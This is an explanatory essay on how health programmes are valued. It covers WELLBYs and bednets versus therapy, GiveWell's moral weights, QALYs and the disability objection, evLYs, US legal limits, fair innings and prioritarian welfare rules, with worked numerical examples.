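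The analysis compared bednets with therapy using a range of neutral levels and three views about death. The views were the deprivation account, the view that infants lose less by dying than older children do because they are less connected to their own futures, and Epicureanism, which holds that death is not bad for the person who dies. Bednets did 1.3 times as much good per dollar as therapy under the assumptions most favourable to bednets, and therapy did 12 times as much as bednets under the least favourable. Bednets did more good than therapy only on the deprivation account with a neutral level below 1.

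The Happier Lives Institute once estimated that therapy from StrongMinds was about eight to ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers. A November 2024 update to its *Response to GiveWell’s assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) gives a lower figure of 5.3 times, or 40 WELLBYs per $1,000.

A rough calculation shows how much still depends on the neutral level. GiveWell estimates that $10,000 might prevent two children from dying of malaria, or $5,000 per death. If each child would have lived 50 more years at 5 out of 10, the result is:

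| Neutral level for living | WELLBYs per death prevented | WELLBYs per $1,000 | Better buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 250 | 50 | Preventing malaria deaths |
| 2 | 150 | 30 | Therapy |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | Therapy |

The two are equal if the neutral level is 1, or about 1.7 if the children would have lived 60 more years. These figures exclude the parents' grief and the non-fatal illness that malaria programmes prevent, both of which would favour preventing malaria.

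Critics objected that the institute treated its whole range of assumptions as reasonable without defending it. The institute replied that it wanted to cover views that some reasonable people hold, and that including a view did not mean considering it as likely as the others. It left donors to choose their own assumptions, which is fair for a comparison, but it also recommended StrongMinds as the most effective way it knew of to help people. Critics pointed out that it could not do this without rejecting the assumptions under which bednets do more good than StrongMinds.

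GiveWell (2025) reports that its own analysis in WELLBYs found StrongMinds less cost-effective than its top charities. GiveWell used the deprivation account and a neutral level of 0.5, both of which favour saving lives, and was also less optimistic about how well the therapy works.

Surveys have not settled where the neutral level is. The British survey that put it at about 2 had 75 respondents. A survey of 70 poor people in Ghana and Kenya found 0.56, and early results from 600 people in the United States, Brazil and China suggested 2.5. The rough calculation above favours preventing malaria if we use the African figure, and therapy if we use either of the others. The African respondents are the most like the people these charities help, which is a reason to give their answer more weight, but 70 people are too few to settle the question.

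### How GiveWell compares deaths with incomes

GiveWell, which directed $397 million to charities in 2024, does not use WELLBYs as its main measure. Its unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell listed these weights in July 2025:

| Outcome | Units |
| --- | --- |
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 |
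| Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a 40-year-old | 86 |
| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |

Until 2019 the weights mostly reflected the personal values of GiveWell's staff, who gave 48 units to preventing a child's death and 85 to preventing an adult's. GiveWell then paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to ask people like those GiveWell's grants are meant to help about their own values.

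*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey, in which IDinsight interviewed 1,820 adults from poor households in four regions of Kenya and Ghana. Respondents consumed about $750 worth of goods a year on average, adjusted for local prices, and fewer than half could read and write. After using pictures to explain probability, interviewers described a new disease with a 20 in 1,000 risk of death over ten years. They then asked how much each person would pay, in instalments, for a medicine or vaccine that cut the risk by 5 or 10 in 1,000.

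The researchers left out the 37 per cent of people who had failed a test of understanding. The rest would pay $393 on average for the smaller reduction, which implies a VSL of about $79,000. That is more than double what analysts get by scaling down rich countries' values with an income elasticity of 1.5. But respondents had the same trouble with small risks as people in rich countries. The larger reduction was twice as big as the smaller one, but people who heard about it first offered only 48 per cent more than those who heard about the smaller one first.

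Interviewers also asked people to choose between programmes for their community. When the programmes saved people of different ages, respondents strongly favoured the young. Saving someone aged 5 to 18 counted 0.79 times as much as saving a child under five, and saving someone aged 19 to 40 only 0.11 times as much. The estimate for people over 40 was negative, which would mean saving them was bad. This is probably a fault of the statistical model, which assumed everyone had the same preferences. When people were spending their own money, they valued reducing a young child's risk only 1.2 times as much as reducing their own risk.

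In another set of choices, one programme saved more children's lives and the other gave more households a cash transfer of $1,000. (One table in the article puts the transfer at $100, but the stated value per life fits $1,000.) On average, saving a child was worth about 91 transfers. The standard error was 44, so the true average could plausibly be from about 5 to 178. The estimates were 15 in Kenya and 201 in Ghana, and both were even less certain.

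The main difficulty was that 38 per cent of respondents always chose to save more children, even when the alternative was 10,000 transfers. Taken literally, their answers put no upper limit on the value of a child's life. Yet parents offered an average of $465 to reduce their own young child's risk by 5 in 1,000. They may have been unable to pay more, or, as GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) suggests, people may have given interviewers the answer they thought they should give.

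GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) concluded that respondents put more value on saving lives, relative to reducing poverty, than GiveWell's existing weights did. GiveWell combined the survey with its earlier work and set the value of preventing any death at 100 units. In 2020 it adjusted this value for age after surveying about 70 of its largest donors. GiveWell says it is not satisfied with the result, which it describes as a set of "ad hoc projects and practical adjustments". The figure of 100 is best read as a compromise that takes account of the survey, since the survey was far too imprecise to produce that figure by itself.

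### What GiveWell has changed since

In 2025 GiveWell paid IDinsight to pilot better ways of asking people about these trade-offs in Kenya and India. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that techniques meant to make answers more realistic did not make them more consistent. About a quarter of respondents still said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh saving one more child. Almost everyone refused to trade between cash and access to family planning. IDinsight recommended returning to the 2019 method of asking people what they would pay.

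In September 2025, GiveWell (2025) announced a small experiment in which it would judge programmes that raise incomes as if preventing a death were worth 50 doublings of consumption instead of 100. It planned to spend up to $10 million on such programmes in the first year, less than 3 per cent of its 2024 total, and kept the standard weights for everything else.

Even at this ratio, preventing deaths does far more good than giving cash. By GiveWell's rough figures, $10,000 can either prevent two deaths from malaria or double the consumption of about 15 people for a year. At 100 to 1, preventing the two deaths is worth 200 doublings, compared with 15 for the cash. At 50 to 1, it is worth 100, still almost seven times as much. Cash would do more good only if preventing a death were worth less than 7.5 doublings. The figure for cash leaves out benefits to neighbours and to health, and GiveWell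 now thinks that GiveDirectly, the main charity giving cash, is three to four times as cost-effective as it used to estimate. But GiveWell says GiveDirectly's main programme still falls short of the new threshold.

### Separate prices for death and illness

GiveWell gets its weight for disability from its weights for death. It divides the value of preventing a death at each age by the years a person of that age has left, then averages the results. Preventing the death of a 40-year-old, who has about 37 years left, is worth 86 units, or 2.3 units per year. The average leaves out children under 10, whose weights are low relative to the years they have left, but the method still keeps the values of death and illness roughly consistent.

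Government analysts often use separate prices instead. HM Treasury lists one for a prevented death, another for a year of life expectancy and a third for a QALY. Suppose an agency values each prevented death at the illustrative VSL of $12 million and each healthy year at the VSLY of $500,000. Programme A is then worth $120 million and programme C $100 million, so A ranks higher even though C produces twice as many QALYs.

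This happens because the agency values each healthy year at $1.2 million in A and $500,000 in C. If it used $500,000 for both, C would be worth $100 million and A $50 million, and at $1.2 million they would be worth $240 million and $120 million. British values produce a similar gap. Preventing the death of a 75-year-old with ten healthy years left is worth £1.694 million in human costs alone, while ten QALYs at the Treasury's 2019 value are worth about £700,000, and inflation since then does not close the gap.

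A defender of separate prices could reply that 75-year-olds would pay more than other people for each year they have left, and some of the evidence on age supports this. But a price based on what people would pay to avoid death may be too high for pain. At $500,000 per healthy year, sparing one patient a year of mild pain is worth $25,000, and few people would or could pay that much. C would need to be worth $30,000 per patient to match A at $120 million. An analyst who uses willingness to pay for both programmes may be right to prefer A, but she has to ask the patients in C what they would pay. An analyst who wants to produce the most healthy life should use the same price for every QALY, which favours C.

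## Disability and poor health: whether a saved year should count for less

If every QALY has the same value, saving people who will never be in full health counts for less. Suppose the three 25-year-olds in programme B have a lasting disability with a health weight of 0.6. Each would still live 55 more years, but B falls from 165 QALYs to 99, just below A's 100. The threat to their lives, the treatment and its cost are the same as before. Saving two healthy 25-year-olds would count for 110 QALYs, more than saving all three people with the disability.

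In 2019 the National Council on Disability, which advises the US government, objected that quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) place a lower value on treatments that extend disabled people's lives. *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), from the disability rights group DREDF, suggests that "devalued" is a better word than "adjusted".

Part of the problem may be that the weights are too low, since patients tend to rate their own condition higher than the public does. A weight of 0.9 would raise B to about 149 QALYs. But the objection stands even if 0.6 is right, because it concerns whether someone who will live less well has a weaker claim to be saved.

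The objection is strongest when the public rates a condition as worse than being dead, because saving the life of someone with that condition then counts as a loss. Schneider (2021) points out in *The QALY is ableist* that people with such conditions usually consider their lives well worth living.

### Harris and double jeopardy

The philosopher John Harris denies that the length or quality of a person's future affects how strong a claim she has to be saved. In *Why Kill the Cabin Boy?*, Harris (2020) restates the principle from his book *The Value of Life* that everyone who wants to go on living has something they value equally, "the rest of our lives", whether they are 17 or 70, in perfect health or terminally ill. On this view, cutting that short against their wishes does each of them the same injustice. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* explains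 that, for Harris, a life has value because the person living it values it. Someone whose suffering is incurable may stop valuing her life, but a low health score does not show that she has.

Harris also made the charge of "double jeopardy" well known. As *Refined utilitarianism in practice* (2026) describes it, a disabled person first has a lower quality of life, and then gets lower priority for treatment because of it.

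The charge needs further argument. A patient with a weak heart is also unlucky twice if surgeons give the only operating slot to someone more likely to survive, and many people would accept that decision. Harris's principle supplies an argument, but Wilkinson and Savulescu (2014), in *Disability, discrimination and death*, object that it seems to give a patient with a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a few days, at vast expense, the same claim as a patient whom a cheap treatment would certainly save for many years.

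Harris can answer part of this. Even if all claims are equally strong, a hospital can try to satisfy as many as possible without judging whose life is better. Treating ten patients who each have a 90 per cent chance of survival saves about nine, and treating ten who each have a 9 per cent chance saves about one. The resources each patient needs matter for the same reason, since a bed that one patient occupies for ten months could have served ten patients for a month each.

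This answer does not account for how long each person would live. If a hospital can save either a baby who will live for a week or one who will live to 80, Harris's principle gives it no reason to choose the second, yet few people would choose at random. His principle also does not help the disabled people in B when the alternative is A, because it counts lives regardless of health, and A saves ten while B saves three. Someone who wants B's years to count in full is defending a narrower claim, that analysts may count years but should not discount them for disability.

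### From one patient to two

Wilkinson and Savulescu argue that even this narrower claim is mistaken. They write about newborns in intensive care and begin with one patient, Betty. Two operations would each save her life, at the same cost and for the same number of years, but one would leave her with cerebral palsy and a cognitive impairment and the other with neither. Her doctor should plainly choose the second, but an analyst who ignored quality of life would have no reason to prefer it.

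Wilkinson and Savulescu then replace the two operations with two babies, Ingmar and Julian, of whom the doctor can save only one. Ingmar would survive unimpaired and Julian would survive with the impairments. They think that if the difference in quality is a reason to choose one operation over the other for Betty, it is also a reason to save Ingmar.

Harris rejects that last step. If Betty could choose, she would want to survive without the impairments. But Julian would want to live just as much as Ingmar would, so respecting what patients want means choosing the better operation for Betty but not favoring either boy. Wilkinson and Savulescu reply that newborns have no preferences about treatment, so the reason for choosing Betty's operation must be that an unimpaired life is better for her, and that would be true of Ingmar's life too.

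This reply shows that saving Ingmar probably does more good, but not that the doctor should save him. Julian dies if the doctor saves Ingmar, whereas Betty loses nothing when her doctor picks the better operation.

Wilkinson and Savulescu accept that equality has some weight. They would usually treat patients alike when the differences between them are modest, partly because doctors' predictions are unreliable. In their view, a doctor should not favour a baby with a 22 per cent chance of survival over one with a 20 per cent chance, or a cheerful child over a melancholic one. Maximising QALYs, by contrast, would mean putting A ahead of the disabled people in B for the sake of a single QALY.

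Wilkinson and Savulescu would let quality of life decide when the gap is large. They compare two rare conditions that require a ventilator for life. Children with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome need the ventilator only when they sleep, and can run, talk and go to school during the day. Children with the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy become almost completely paralysed, and often can move only their eyes. If a hospital could ventilate only one child, Wilkinson and Savulescu would choose the one with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome.

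The weights that analysts would use for such a choice are uncertain. Caregivers' reports on muscular dystrophy and spinal muscular atrophy gave an average weight of 0.36, with the middle half of the answers ranging from 0.11 to 0.65. If ventilation costs $100,000 a year, a QALY costs about $900,000 at the lower weight and $154,000 at the higher one. Adults with a similar degree of paralysis generally report being happy, and their ratings of their own lives fall within the normal range. Wilkinson and Savulescu answer that Betty's doctor should still choose the better operation, however well people adapt. They are right about Betty, but when the choice is between two patients, the size of the difference matters, and by their own argument a modest difference should not decide who lives.

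The philosopher Dan Brock made a different objection, that giving disabled patients lower priority conflicts with "the equal moral worth of persons". Wilkinson and Savulescu reply that a doctor can consider a treatment less valuable without considering the patient less valuable, and that she would save both patients if she could. The distinction is sound, though it may not comfort a patient who is turned away. Wilkinson and Savulescu also allow that hospitals should perhaps not give disabled patients lower priority if doing so would reinforce a belief that disabled people's lives are worth less.

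### The value of cures

Defenders of the QALY reply that the same weights favour disabled people when a treatment improves their health. Curing the three people in B of a condition with a weight of 0.6 would add 0.4 QALYs a year for each person, or 66 for the three of them over 55 years. If analysts set the weight at 1 to avoid discrimination, the cure would add no QALYs. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses whether US drug prices are fair, responded to NCD that discarding measures of quality would mean ignoring what patients say about their own lives.

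Some evidence supports this reply. Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, looked for published analyses of rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease that compared disabled with non-disabled patients. In 9 of the 11 they found, treatment gained more QALYs or was better value in the disabled group. They concluded that QALY-based analysis does not seem to inherently disadvantage disabled patients.

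That is useful evidence about which patients tend to lose out, but 11 analyses of three diseases are too few to settle the question. Sicker patients often have more health to regain, so a treatment for a disabling disease can easily score well. The objection, however, is about treatments that save someone's life and leave their disability unchanged. A cure for spinal injuries would score highly if one existed, but that score would not help a person with a spinal injury who needs a cancer drug.

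### Why fairness may call for a lottery

Broome defends a lottery with the case of two people who have had equally good lives until a disease leaves one of them in permanently poor health. Later an unrelated threat endangers both, and only one can be saved. Broome argues that it would be unfair to ask the sick person to give up her life because of a misfortune she has already suffered. He thinks a lottery with equal odds is fairest, and that fairness may be important enough to decide the matter.

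Broome keeps fairness separate from goodness. He concludes that the healthier outcome is better whether a doctor is choosing between two women or between two treatments for one patient. Fairness matters only in the first case, because the two women have competing claims. It would be simpler to justify the lottery by saying that saving either woman does the same amount of good, but that would absurdly allow a doctor with one patient to toss a coin between a treatment that would leave her well and an equally costly one that would leave her ill.

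This account is better than Harris's or Wilkinson and Savulescu's because it explains why quality should decide Betty's treatment without automatically deciding between Ingmar and Julian. It is also harder to apply. If the two women are 25 and have the prospects in the worked case, saving the healthy one gains 55 QALYs and saving the other gains 33. A lottery gains 44 on average, 11 fewer than saving the healthy one. Broome's example does not show how many QALYs a health service should be willing to give up for the sake of fairness, or what it should do when it must choose between ten people and three.

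### Known victims and the rule of rescue

Fairness might also favour a known victim over an unknown one. Imagine 1,000 people who are alike in every relevant way. One threat will certainly kill a particular woman among them, and another will kill one of the 1,000 at random. Society can stop only one. Either choice prevents one death, so expected utility theory is indifferent between them. But if society stops the random threat, the woman faces certain death while everyone else is safe. If it stops the threat to her instead, all 1,000 share the remaining risk equally, which seems fairer.

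The economist Peter Diamond used a two-person version of this case in 1967 to argue against expected utility theory. Broome replies that the theory is right about goodness and that fairness is a separate reason to save the woman.

People are often willing to spend much more to save known victims. Sinclair (2021), in *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, discusses the "rule of rescue", an apparent duty to save someone in imminent danger even when the money would do more good elsewhere. In his example, the public would have been outraged if the Chilean government had refused to rescue the miners trapped at Copiapó in 2010 because the cost per life-year was 20 per cent above the usual limit for healthcare. Health services behave similarly. Everyone in Britain who needs kidney dialysis gets it, although by one estimate the budget that gains 10 QALYs from dialysis would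 gain 1,197 from campaigns to stop smoking.

It is hard to see why being identified should matter so much. Sinclair describes panels in the British health service that consider funding requests for individual patients with unusual needs. Suppose a panel meets a patient and pays for her drug. A week later, officials draw up a general policy using the normal limits on cost, and a patient with the same condition gets nothing. Telling him that the panel had met the other patient would not justify the difference.

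Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein suggest that people are really reacting to how concentrated a risk is. In studies, people worried more about a vaccine when only a tenth of the population was vulnerable to its side effects than when everyone was, even though it would kill about 1,000 people either way. A trapped miner is the extreme case, a group of one with a 100 per cent risk of death. But Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that policy should follow this reaction, because each person belongs to many groups and the choice of group can be arbitrary.

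Sinclair replies that analysts can use everything they know about each person's risk. Suppose 10,000 people out of 50,000 carry a gene that gives them a 10 per cent chance of dying from a vaccine. If analysts know who the carriers are, those people face a 10 per cent risk. If nobody knows, all 50,000 face a 2 per cent risk. He thinks people at high risk have a stronger claim because they can expect to die younger than others, which is a version of the fair innings view.

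Bettina Schöne-Seifert objects that favouring people known to be at high risk would lead to absurd policies. A health service could skip cheap screening, wait until the same patients were dying, and then treat them at greater cost and with more suffering. Sinclair answers that priority depends on who is actually at risk, whether or not anyone has identified them, so screening has the same priority as rescue. This avoids the absurd policies, but it also removes much of the known victim's advantage, because a person with an undetected fatal disease has as strong a claim as a miner trapped underground. Diamond's argument still applies when chance really does determine who the victim will be.

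A preference for people who would die young cannot explain why we would also rescue elderly miners. Sinclair adds that people value the chance to say goodbye, put their affairs in order and come to terms with death, so an extra month is worth much more to someone who has had little warning. This could justify paying more for the first few weeks after a rescue, but not for the years that follow. Neither this argument nor Diamond's seems strong enough to justify a rescue when the same money could have prevented ten other deaths.

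### Equal value of life-years

ICER has tried to remove the discount for disability from the measure itself. Its equal value of life-years (evLY) gives every added year the same weight, 0.851, the average health of the US population. Health improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs.

| Programme | QALYs | evLYs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 85 |
| B, full health | 165 | 140 |
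| B, health weight of 0.6 | 99 | 140 |
| C | 200 | 200 |

The new measure restores B's lead over A and gives the people in B the same score whether or not they are disabled. Healthy survivors' scores fall because 0.851 is less than 1. Programme C extends nobody's life, so its score does not change.

The evLY's fault is that it doesn't distinguish between treatments that extend life equally but leave patients with different quality of life. Suppose two cancer drugs each add ten years, one at a quality weight of 0.8 and the other, because of its side effects, at 0.4. They gain 8 and 4 QALYs, but both gain 8.5 evLYs. If the second drug is slightly cheaper, it counts as better value under the evLY, although any patient would want the first. PIPC, a patient advocacy group, lists this among the measure's drawbacks.

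The total can also depend on the order in which treatments arrive. A drug that both saves a patient's life and cures her disability scores 0.851 for each added year. If one drug saves her and a later one cures her, the first scores 0.851 a year and the second adds 0.4, because her weight before the cure is 0.6. She ends up equally healthy either way, but the two drugs together score almost 50 per cent more.

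ICER reports QALYs and evLYs side by side, so readers can see when the two measures differ. Reporting both seems the best way to use the QALY, given this fault. But DREDF argues that using the QALY breaks disability discrimination law even alongside an alternative.

### What US law allows

American law restricts some uses of QALYs but does not ban them. The earliest current limits come from the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and are set out in the Social Security Administration's *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which the act set up to compare treatments, may not use a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what care is cost-effective or recommended. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, may not use one to decide what it covers or pays.

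In 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act gave Medicare the power to negotiate some drug prices. The U.S. Code's *Negotiation and renegotiation process* lets Medicare's negotiators consider how well a drug works compared with the alternatives, but bars them from using that evidence in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's.

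Some members of Congress want a broader ban. In February 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill by 211 votes to 208 to stop all federal health programmes from using prices based on QALYs, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances GOP-led Protecting Care for All Patients Act*. The bill did not become law. A successor went to two House committees in June 2025, and CongressDocket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) records no further action.

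The widest restriction in force is a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Hospitals, insurers, state agencies and others that receive the department's money may not deny or limit care by using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". HHS declined to extend the rule to measures of quality of life, because giving credit for improvements in quality often helps disabled people. But a measure that gives such credit still may not discount the value of extending a disabled person's life.

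In 2024, 17 states sued over the rule. By August 2026 the federal government had sided with the states that remained in the case, and on 23 September the court struck down the parts of the rule about providing services in the community instead of in institutions. DREDF reports that the judgment leaves the rest of the rule in force, although the states could bring their other claims again.

HHS says that whether a particular use of a measure is lawful depends on the facts, and it exempts academic research. A state agency choosing between A and the disabled people in B could therefore read a study that gives B 99 QALYs, but using that figure to turn B down would probably break the rule. The agency could use the same study's figure of 140 evLYs for B.

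## Extra weight for the young and the worse off

The philosopher Greg Bognar describes a hospital with one dose of a drug and two patients who need it, aged 20 and 70. Whoever gets it will live ten more years in good health. Counting deaths, life-years or QALYs doesn't favor either patient, because saving either one prevents one death and adds ten years in good health. Many people would choose the 20-year-old, because the 70-year-old has already had 50 more years of life. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to isolate the idea that a gain of a given size matters more when it goes to the younger person.

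### Fair innings

Fair innings is the view that people who have not yet had a normal span of life have a stronger claim to more years. Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, set the threshold at 70. On this version, people who die before 70 miss out on a reasonable share of life, and everyone below that age has an equal claim. Years after 70 are a bonus, which society may withdraw when necessary to help others reach 70. B therefore comes before A, because everyone in A has passed 70 and nobody in B has. Taken literally, this rule would put B first even if A saved a thousand people.

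Harris had doubts about the threshold. Suppose two patients aged 30 and 40 need the same place on a dialysis programme. Both are under the threshold of 70, so by that rule the hospital should toss a coin. But the 30-year-old can argue that 40 years looks like a much more reasonable span than 30, and that fairness requires giving her the chance to reach it. If that argument works, a younger patient can use it against an older one at any age.

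He considered a reply that compares living a full life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes to run a mile, a runner stopped after four minutes has had no fairer a chance than one stopped after three. Similarly, if a full life takes 70 years, perhaps 40 years is no fairer an innings than 30. He thought this had some force, but people also value the distance they have covered, even if they don't finish. He settled on a deliberately vague rule. A hospital that cannot save everyone may prefer someone who is clearly not near old age to someone who clearly is. If reasonable people would disagree about who counts as old, it should choose at random.

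Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, replaced the threshold with a scale. He also counted health as well as years, since a person who reaches 70 after decades of illness has had less than one who was well throughout. Oliver (2009), in *An explorative study of “preferred” health care decision rules*, traces this partly to the worry about double jeopardy. Someone who has been disabled since birth has had fewer QALYs than others of the same age, so further gains to her get more weight. The weight is

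(fair lifetime QALYs ÷ the person's expected lifetime QALYs)^(1 + *r*),

where *r* measures aversion to inequality. Williams estimated a fair lifetime total of 61 QALYs for British men. In the professional classes, people who had reached 20 could expect 66 over their whole lives, and people who had reached 80 could expect 73.9. If *r* is zero, a QALY counts as 0.92 at age 20 and 0.83 at age 80.

That difference is too small to matter much, because the figures are averages for everyone who reaches a given age, and most of those people are not about to die. Bognar's younger patient can expect only 20 QALYs without the drug, and his older patient 70. With those totals the weights are 3.05 and 0.87, so the same ten years count three and a half times as much for the 20-year-old. An analyst who uses population averages for patients in mortal danger will greatly understate the priority the formula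 implies.

Bognar defends a graded version, which gives people more weight the fewer years they have lived. Davies (2016), in *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims*, lists two advantages of this over a threshold. First, it doesn't require deciding when old age begins. Second, it doesn't give the young absolute priority, because a large enough gain to an older patient, or gains to enough older patients, can outweigh a younger patient's claim.

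### Three social welfare functions

Adler and colleagues put the graded idea into the language of welfare economics. A social welfare function ranks policies by combining everyone's wellbeing into one number. Let *U* be the wellbeing in a person's whole life if it turns out a certain way, and *V* her expected lifetime wellbeing, the average of *U* over the ways it might turn out, weighted by probability. Let *g* be a function that rises with wellbeing, but more and more slowly, such as the logarithm. The three rules they compare are:

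- **Utilitarian:** add up *V* for everyone.
- **Ex ante prioritarian:** add up *g*(*V*) for everyone. This gives priority to people with poor prospects.
- **Ex post prioritarian:** work out the expected value of *g*(*U*) for each person, then add these up. This gives priority to people whose lives actually turn out badly.

They then define the social value of risk reduction as the amount each total rises, per unit of risk removed, when a policy slightly reduces one person's risk of dying now.

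- **Utilitarian:** *S* = (expected *U* if she survives) − (*U* if she dies now)
- **Ex ante prioritarian:** *g*′(*V*) × *S*, where *g*′(*V*) is the slope of *g* at her expected lifetime wellbeing
- **Ex post prioritarian:** (expected *g*(*U*) if she survives) − (*g*(*U*) if she dies now)

Suppose each healthy year adds one unit of wellbeing for Bognar's patients, so the utilitarian value is 10 for both. If *g* is the logarithm, the ex post value is ln(30/20), or 0.41, for the 20-year-old and ln(80/70), or 0.13, for the 70-year-old. The slope of the logarithm at *V* is 1 ÷ *V*, so if both patients are almost certain to die without the drug, the ex ante values are about 10/20, or 0.50, for the younger patient and 10/70, or 0.14, for the older. Both versions favour the younger patient because *g* is steeper at 20 years than at 70.

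Adler and colleagues prove that this holds for any such *g* and any two people who differ only in age, with the same income and the same risk of death at each stage of life. When the utilitarian gains are equal, both prioritarian rules favour the younger person. When the older person would gain more, both rules reduce her advantage and may reverse it. If *g* is the logarithm, the ex post rule favours the 70-year-old over a 20-year-old who gains ten years only if the 70-year-old gains more than 35 years.

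The VSL lacks this property because it divides *S* by the expected marginal utility of money. If utility is logarithmic and the person's risk of dying this year is small, the VSL is roughly *S* multiplied by her current income. Suppose a woman of 25 earns $20,000 and a woman of 50, further along the same career, earns $60,000. If survival would add the same amount to each woman's lifetime wellbeing, the older woman's VSL is three times as high.

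A full analysis under any of these rules also includes the policy's costs. Taking a dollar from someone lowers her wellbeing, and each rule weights that loss the same way it weights a gain.

### Rich and poor Americans

To see how large the differences are, Adler and colleagues simulated the rules for the United States. They used Census Bureau data on income at each age to build lifetime incomes for people at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, and adjusted national survival rates for the longer lives of the rich. They assumed that people stay in the same percentile all their lives, spend each year's income in that year, get logarithmic utility from it and do not discount the future. For the prioritarian rules they used

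*g*(*w*) = *w*^(1 − *γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*),

where *w* is lifetime wellbeing and a higher *γ* gives more priority to the worse off. When *γ* is 1, the logarithm takes the place of this formula. They tried values of 1 and 2.

At most ages, the VSL of someone at the 90th percentile was more than 20 times that of someone at the 10th. Under all the other rules, the ratio was between 0.5 and 3. The utilitarian rule favoured the rich somewhat because the model treats each year of a richer life as better, and the VSL multiplies that advantage by income. With a *γ* of 1, income made almost no difference, and with a *γ* of 2, reducing a poor person's risk was worth more than reducing a rich person's.

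Values fell with age under every rule except the VSL, which at first rose with age in some income groups and fell only after 40. Adler and colleagues point out that a *γ* of 1 therefore fits a common view about rescue, that the young should come first and income should not matter. This attractive result depends on the utility function and the American income distribution, so it is weak evidence that 1 is the right value. The assumption that nobody moves between income percentiles also exaggerates how unequal lifetime incomes are.

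Unlike the other rules, the prioritarian rules take account of the past. Suppose two 50-year-olds have identical prospects, but one was rich in her thirties and the other was poor. The utilitarian rule and the VSL treat them alike, while both prioritarian rules favour the one who was poor, because her life has gone less well so far.

### B moves ahead of C

The same method can rank the three programmes if we use lifetime healthy years as a proxy for lifetime wellbeing. We assume that everyone in A and B has been healthy until now, and that each person in C will have 80 healthy years if spared the pain and 79.95 otherwise.

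| Programme | QALYs gained | Gain with the logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 10 × ln(85/75) = 1.25 |
| B | 165 | 3 × ln(80/25) = 3.49 |
| C | 200 | 4,000 × ln(80/79.95) = 2.50 |

B now comes first, although C gains more QALYs. The ratio of B's score to A's also rises, from 1.65 to 2.8. With a *γ* of 2, the order stays the same, but B's score is 2.6 times C's instead of 1.4 times.

C's rank depends on how much healthy life the 4,000 patients in pain can expect in total. If they had been ill for much of their lives and could expect fewer than about 57 healthy years overall, C would rank above B. A plain count of QALYs gives C the same score whoever the patients are.

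The logarithm also changes how disability affects the ranking. Suppose the people in B have had a condition with a health weight of 0.6 since birth. They have had the equivalent of 15 healthy years so far and will reach 48 if they survive. Since 48/15 equals 80/25, B still scores 3.49, so the disability does not lower their score. If the disability begins at 25, they go from 25 to 58, and B scores 2.52, which is still twice as much as A and just ahead of C. Unlike the evLY, this method also gives a higher score to a treatment that leaves patients in better health. It therefore avoids much of the double jeopardy problem, at least for people who have been disabled for a long time.

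### When outcomes are uncertain

The two prioritarian rules give the same ranking here because the outcomes are certain. When outcomes are risky, the rules can disagree, and each has an awkward implication. Adler and colleagues note that the utilitarian rule satisfies two appealing principles for judging risky policies, but that no prioritarian rule can satisfy both.

The ex ante Pareto principle requires an analyst to prefer a policy that gives everybody better prospects. The ex post rule violates it. Suppose each person in a group will have 50 healthy years, and an operation would give each of them an even chance of 20 or 82. Each person's expected total would rise to 51, so anyone who wants to maximize their expected healthy years would choose the operation. But the ex post rule gives so much weight to the people who would end up with 20 years that the average logarithm would fall from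 3.91 to 3.70, so the rule ranks the operation as worse than doing nothing.

The other principle is stochastic dominance. Roughly, it requires an analyst to prefer a policy that produces a better pattern of lives whatever happens, ignoring who gets which life. The ex ante rule violates it. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people gets 80 healthy years and which gets 20. Each can expect 50, so the policy's score under the rule is 2 × ln 50, or 7.82. A second policy would give one named person 81 years and the other 21. However the coin lands, both the longer and the shorter life are a year longer under the second policy. Yet the second policy scores only ln 81 + ln 21, or 7.44, so the rule ranks the coin toss higher.

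A defender of the ex ante rule can argue that the coin is fairer because it gives both people a chance. Broome would agree, but he would deny that the added fairness makes the outcome better, because he keeps fairness separate from goodness. On his account, ten more years do equal good for each of Bognar's patients, and any stronger claim the 20-year-old has is a matter of fairness.

Suppose the group in the operation example contains only one patient. Nobody competes with her for treatment, so her doctor has no reason of fairness to refuse the option with the better prospects. Under the ex post rule, the doctor must still refuse it. Some prioritarians would accept this because they think a benefit to someone whose life goes badly is worth more even if nobody else exists. That reason is hard to explain to the patient, who wanted the operation and understood the risk.

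The ex ante rule lets her have it, and is better suited to choices that patients could make for themselves. Ranking the coin toss higher is also less troubling if the rule's score measures goodness and fairness together. But the dispute matters little when choosing between young and old patients, because both rules favour the young.

### Is priority for the young unfair to the old?

Harris imagines a fire that traps a class of students aged 17 to 55, and rescuers can save only some of them. He thinks it would be invidious to shout "youngest first!" and, because of their date of birth, deny people what they all value. Under the prioritarian rules, the rescuers would do more or less that. Counting years of life already favours the young, and these rules favour them further. Williams accepted this consequence and concluded that fair innings requires more discrimination against the elderly than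 efficiency would.

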